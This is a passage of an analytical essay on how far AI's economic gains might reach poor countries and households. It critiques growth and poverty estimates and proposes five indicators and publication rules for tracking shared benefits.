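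That is too large to attribute to AI with any confidence. In a McKinsey survey from April 2023, only a third of companies regularly used generative AI in any part of their business. Finance and information technology may have been growing faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons. Running the same calculation on years before ChatGPT would help rule this out, but Gambacorta and colleagues report no such check.

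The paper also converts the result into national figures. On average, AI adds 0.6 percentage points more to growth in advanced economies, and 0.4 points more in emerging economies, than in Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect. The size of Cambodia's own effect is unknown, because the country effect would absorb it. The calculation assumes the same improvement in preparedness in every country, so the 0.2-point gap between the two groups comes only from their different mixes of industries. Counting Hong Kong and Singapore, which are rich, as emerging economies also makes the gap look smaller.

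### Models of the gap between countries

Models can include effects that trials and comparisons miss, such as changes in trade and investment, but their results depend heavily on what economists assume. In a working paper for the IMF, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from an assumed gain in American productivity and scale it for every other region:

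Region's gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the US) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could substantially affect. Access is 1 if a region can freely obtain AI technology. In the high case, American productivity rises by 4.3 per cent over ten years. A country with half the preparedness and half the exposure of the United States would gain a quarter as much, or 1.1 per cent. If export controls cut its access to 0.5, the gain would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

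Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy. In the model, output rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more.

| Region | Rise in output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, but the gap between them widens. If the average income is $50,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one, the high case adds $2,700 per person in the rich country and $27 in the poor one. This raises the ratio of their average incomes from 50 to 51.3.

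The formula makes a wider gap almost inevitable, because a country that is less prepared for AI and less exposed to it than the United States can't gain more from AI than the United States does. That may be realistic for office work, but exposure counts only the jobs a country already has. A district with no doctors has no medical jobs for AI to affect, so the formula counts no benefit there from AI medical advice, although the district may need it most. The World Bank is optimistic largely because it thinks AI can supply expertise where it is scarce.

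The BIS (2026) argues that stronger infrastructure, skills and institutions could help emerging economies catch up in the long run. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, raising poorer countries' preparedness to the level of the best prepared in their group narrows the gap but does not close it.

The size of the gains is even less certain than their distribution. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates of productivity gains over ten years, both made with the same framework. Daron Acemoglu gets 0.7 per cent by assuming that firms can profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks and save 27 per cent of labour costs on them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 6.8 per cent by assuming 30 per cent of tasks and savings of 40 per cent. The different assumptions about tasks and savings account for almost all of the tenfold gap.

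The gap between developing and advanced economies can narrow even when AI slows the process, so the trend alone is not evidence of AI's effect. In the most optimistic scenario in the *World Development Report*, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster, so the gap in total output keeps narrowing. But their lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so the gap is wider than it would have been without AI. About two thirds of the difference in productivity gains between the two groups comes from advanced economies' higher use of AI, which could change.

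Much larger effects are possible if AI automates nearly all work. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that this automation happens in rich countries over 15 years, that their growth reaches 18 per cent a year, and that poorer countries follow ten years later. Under these assumptions, the delay leaves average income in poorer countries at about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI when rich countries did. Ten years of growth multiplies income by 5.2 at 18 per cent a year but by only 1.2 at 2 per cent, so the same delay means far more lost income when growth is fast.

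This result compares late adoption with early adoption. In the same model, poor countries still become much richer than they would be without AI. The widening gap also depends on assuming that automation requires expensive machines. If later growth came mainly from ideas that anyone could copy for free, poor countries could catch up quickly. If robots still couldn't do most physical work, those countries could specialise in it.

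### How large an effect the poverty count could show

AI's effect would have to be large to be noticeable in the global count of people in extreme poverty. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 1 per cent. Only people who would otherwise live on between $2.97 and $3.00 a day would cross the $3.00 poverty line.

The World Bank data behind the earlier comparison of poverty lines give a rough idea of how many people that is. In 2024, about 540 million people lived on less than $2.38 and 817 million on less than $3.00, so there were about 4.5 million people for each cent in between. Between $3.00 and $8.30, there are 2.9 billion people, or about 5.5 million for each cent. If the number close to the line is somewhere between these averages, the calculation is:

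2.97 cents × 4.5 to 5.5 million people per cent = 13 to 16 million people

If everyone on Earth consumed 1 per cent more, the global poverty rate would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a smaller change than the World Bank made in a routine revision in September 2026, which lowered its count of people in poverty in 2024 by 22.5 million. A 1 per cent rise or fall in everyone's consumption would therefore be hard to see in the poverty count.

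The next table applies the same calculation to other effects. For the IMF cases, it uses the results for low-income countries and assumes that 70 per cent of the extra output reaches households, as the Bank does when it updates old consumption surveys.

| AI's effect on consumption near the line | People lifted above $3.00 | Compared with the revision of 22.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (IMF low case, after ten years) | 8 to 10 million | Less than half |
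| 1% | 13 to 16 million | About two thirds |
| 1.9% (IMF high case, after ten years) | 25 to 30 million | Slightly more |
| 5% | 64 to 78 million | About three times |

Even an effect larger than the revisions would be hard to attribute to AI, because economists would also need to know how consumption would have grown without AI. Predicting that growth to within half a percentage point a year would be very good for countries exposed to droughts, wars and swings in commodity prices. But after five years, the predicted level of consumption could still be off by 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 33 to 40 million people. Adding an error the size of the September revision brings the total to 55 to 63 million.

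The global count could therefore reveal an AI effect of roughly 5 per cent over five years, or about one percentage point of extra growth a year for people near the line. The IMF's high case produces less than half that effect in ten years, when errors in predicting growth without AI would also be larger. If the effect grew by a point a year from 2026, it would reach 5 per cent in 2031. In September 2026, the latest year with enough surveys was 2024. With the same delay, the estimate for 2031 would appear in about 2033, and some of its surveys could date from as early as 2028.

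## A set of measures that could be checked

The global poverty count is unlikely to show AI's effect before the 2030s. To test sooner whether AI's benefits are shared, statisticians and researchers would need to measure the steps through which an AI system could affect a household's living standard. They could cover those steps with five indicators.

| Step | Indicator | Data source | Countries covered today |
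|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lowest monthly cost, including tax and mobile data, of getting a fixed set of tasks done to a fixed standard in the main local language, as a share of average household consumption in the poorest fifth | Price lists, language tests, household surveys | Prices for most countries where AI is on sale, but tests in far fewer languages |
| Use | Share of people aged 15 and over who got help from an AI system in the past seven days, on anyone's device, for each fifth of the population ranked by consumption | A new question in household consumption surveys | Apparently no low-income country; EU countries share a survey question on AI use, but not in a consumption survey |
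| Effect | Average effect of offering people an AI tool on their consumption, profits, health or learning after at least a year, separately for the poorer and richer half of participants | Randomised trials, registered in advance | A few, including Kenya and Ghana, mostly from shorter trials |
| Living standards | Yearly growth in average consumption per person, after inflation, in the poorest tenth and the poorest fifth | Two comparable household surveys | Countries with two recent comparable surveys, such as India |
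| Profits | Share of the profits and market value of a fixed list of AI companies that belongs to each country and wealth group | Company accounts, share registers, wealth statistics | Partial data for the United States, little elsewhere |

### Likely errors and misleading versions

The price indicator adapts a United Nations target for broadband, which counts as affordable if it costs at most 2 per cent of gross national income (GNI) per person. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, a blog post, applies this test to ChatGPT and concludes that people with average incomes can afford the $20 Plus plan in only a handful of wealthy countries. But the plan passes the test wherever GNI per person is at least $12,000:

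$20 × 12 / 0.02 = $12,000

All of the more than 80 countries that the World Bank classifies as high-income are above that level. A bigger problem with the test is that it uses average income. If the poorest fifth of people receive 6 per cent of a country's income, their average income is 30 per cent of the national average. A plan that costs 2 per cent of the national average then costs 6.7 per cent of theirs.

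A cheap plan may also work poorly in the user's language, so the indicator sets a minimum quality. Testers would set equivalent tasks in every country, such as explaining a medicine label, and find the cheapest service that gets enough of them right. Where a free chatbot passes, the only cost counted would be mobile data. This understates the cost for anyone without a phone, so statisticians should also publish the price of a basic smartphone. They should publish the price of the best model on sale too, because otherwise a company could present the falling cost of meeting an old standard as equal access while its best models remained unaffordable.

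A national average is a misleading measure of AI use. Suppose a country is divided into five equal groups by consumption, and 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30 per cent of people in them use AI, from poorest to richest. The average is 10 per cent. If use rises to 30 and 60 per cent in the two richest groups, the average doubles although nothing has changed for the other three fifths of the population. A breakdown by consumption probably makes the gap look too wide, because people who get AI advice through a telephone line or a neighbour may not report it in a survey, and they are likely to be poorer than average.

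Published trials probably make AI tools look better than they are, because companies have little reason to publicise failures. If researchers ran 40 trials of a useless tool, about one would find a statistically significant benefit by chance. Registering every trial before it starts lets outsiders see that the other 39 took place.

Companies can also report what a tool produced instead of what it changed for people. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes dashboards that an aid team in Burkina Faso made from clinic registers with Claude's help. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the gap, but the women benefit only if more of them get help during birth. A trial could test whether they do by comparing clinics with and without dashboards.

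The growth indicator for the poorest uses only actual surveys, because nowcasts are calculated by assuming that the poor share in growth. It includes both the poorest tenth and the poorest fifth because the tenth is a small group, about 800 households in a survey of 8,000. Doubling the group reduces the margin of error by roughly 30 per cent. The indicator is most likely to err by overstating growth, since new questionnaires tend to record more consumption than old ones. It can't separate AI's effect from that of a good harvest, but it could reveal a problem that figures on access and use would miss. If AI use rose in a country while the consumption of its poorest fifth fell, nobody could reasonably cite the rise in use as proof that the poor were better off.

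Profits need careful arithmetic because some AI companies lose money. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and another loses $8 billion, and Americans own 90 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second. Their share of total profit is:

(0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 8) / (10 − 8) = 290%

Reporting profits and losses separately, alongside shares of market value, avoids such results. Share registers often name a fund rather than the investor behind it, so the indicator would overstate how much goes to financial centres such as Luxembourg. It would also tend to understate how much the very richest own. Counting owners instead of what they own would be misleading. A company could accurately announce that 50 million savers hold its shares through pension funds, even if together they own only 5 per cent of it.

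### What companies and the United Nations have delivered

In February 2026, at the summit in New Delhi, leading AI companies made a voluntary promise to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian developers among the signatories. They have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to do so, and are expected to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting system that grew out of the G7.

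The promise leaves companies a lot of freedom. According to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the data should help researchers and policymakers understand AI's effect on jobs, skills and productivity, but a company could provide such data without showing whether its users are rich or poor. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) adds that companies may share the data themselves or through international collaborations. The signatories also promised to improve how they test AI in underrepresented languages, which could supply the tests that the price indicator needs.

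Microsoft and Anthropic were already publishing figures by country before the summit. OpenAI first did so six months after it, in *From asking to doing* (2026). The latest edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026. It breaks use down by age and by typically masculine or feminine names, but not by income, and it leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If people in rich countries use these more, as seems likely, the data understate how far ahead those countries are.

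No organisation appears to publish a regular index of how much AI has benefited people at different income levels. Anthropic's report comes closest in name, because one of its five parts is headed "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". The report is an annual self-assessment with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith". She cites the hopes of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic (2026) has also run a survey since April that asks how people think AI is changing their work. Surveys of Claude users can't show how people without AI are faring.

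The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reviews other people's research and does not run its own surveys. Its requests for better statistics and more data from AI developers don't oblige anyone to produce a particular figure.

### Rules for publishing the results

Whoever publishes the indicators should fix the definitions, countries and publication dates before seeing any results. A company that could choose among five unrelated measures after seeing the results would nearly always have good news to report, even if AI had changed nothing. If each measure is as likely to improve as to worsen by chance, at least one will improve 31 times out of 32. If a definition later has to change, statisticians should publish the old and new versions together for at least one year.

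Relative and absolute changes should appear together, along with the levels behind them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) groups countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and shows how much the number of weekly users in each group has grown since July 2023. Growth was fastest in the less developed countries. OpenAI presents this and its other findings as evidence of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". But the gap between countries can widen even when use grows faster in the less developed ones. If weekly users rose from 1 to 10 per thousand people in the least developed countries and from 50 to 250 in the most developed, use would grow tenfold in the first group and fivefold in the second, while the gap widened from 49 to 240 users per thousand.

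Rankings are even less informative. In August, OpenAI announced that "the adoption gap is closing" and illustrated this with a map of how 144 countries had moved up or down in messages per person between the first two quarters of 2026. The average rank of 144 countries is always 72.5, whatever happens to the gap. A country can also climb while falling further behind:

| Messages per person | First quarter | Second quarter |
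|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 100 | 130 |
| Country B | 11 | 11.5 |
| Country C | 10 | 12 |

Country C overtakes country B, but the leader goes from sending 10 times as many messages per person as country C to sending 10.8 times as many. OpenAI also reports that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere, which is better evidence. But Oceania includes Australia, whose progress would not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Anthropic found no evidence that countries with low use of Claude were catching up between August and November 2025. The two companies looked at different products and periods, so both could be right.

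For living standards, the rule is to always publish results at three lines, $3.00, $8.30 and $30 a day, and to use the prosperity gap to capture gains among people who stay below a line. A publisher who found progress only at $30 would then also have to show the results at $3.00 and $8.30.

Tables should mark every country whose figure is estimated from its neighbours' figures, and rankings should leave those countries out. Averages should be shown both with and without these countries, which made up most of sub-Saharan Africa in Microsoft's first table.

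Error ranges should include uncertainty from the choice of method as well as from sampling. If consumption grew by 2 per cent in the poorest fifth and 3 per cent in the richest, and each figure could be off by two points, the report should say that nobody knows which group gained more. Companies that want to announce progress won't like such results, which will be common in the first few years.

### Objections

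Poor countries already struggle to pay for their surveys, but adding questions about AI to them would cost little. Ten extra minutes in each of 10,000 interviews comes to about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 working days for one interviewer, plus training and translation. Trials and entirely new surveys are much more expensive. Companies that advertise shared benefits could reasonably help pay for them through a fund that gives the companies no say over the questions or the publication of results. Starting with good data from a few countries where many people are very poor would be more useful than collecting weak data everywhere.

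Chat records raise serious privacy concerns because they may contain medical or financial details, but none of the five indicators requires them. Figures on use by income would come from people who agree to an interview, and statistical offices have long experience of keeping such answers confidential. For studies that do use chat records, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes one way to reduce the risk. Software removes personal details and sorts messages into categories, so no researcher reads them, and OpenAI adds small random errors to the published totals. These errors matter most where there are few users. An error of 50 messages changes a count of 10,000 by 0.5 per cent, but a count of 100 by 50 per cent.

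This also partly answers the objection that companies will publish only what suits them. Outsiders can survey households and collect prices without a company's permission, but they need its help to check usage figures or find out who owns a private firm. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the company's own questions rather than outside researchers' questions. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analysed the results independently, but Anthropic ran the data collection. This is better than having Anthropic choose the questions too, but a stronger arrangement would let a national statistical office inspect the underlying counts in confidence, as many such offices already do with data from other businesses.

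People will be tempted to game any indicator that matters. A company judged on weekly use could put a chatbot in front of a phone network's customer service and count everyone who called about a bill as an AI user. One judged on the price of a fixed set of tasks could train a cheap model on exactly those tasks. Showing use beside the results of trials would expose the first trick, because more people would be using AI without being any better off. Changing the test questions each year and keeping them secret until the test would make the second harder. Some gaming would remain, which is a reason not to tie large payments to any single indicator.

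Combining the five indicators into one index would require someone to decide how much each counts. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as both access to AI's gains and opportunities and their fair distribution, but access can improve while distribution becomes less fair. Suppose an index averages five scores that all start at 50. If access and use rise to 80, living standards among the poorest fall to 20, and the other two scores stay the same, the index rises to 56. The most persuasive argument for an index is that the public needs one simple number. Few people will read a table of five indicators with error ranges, and complicated measures of poverty have attracted far less attention than the headcount.

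Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) says that "no single metric is perfect" and that Microsoft will add others to its count of users. If there has to be a headline number, the best candidate is the share of people in the poorest fifth who got help from AI in the past week. It is easy to understand, and more use among the rich can't raise it. Whoever publishes it should call it a measure of use, because it doesn't show whether the help did people any good.
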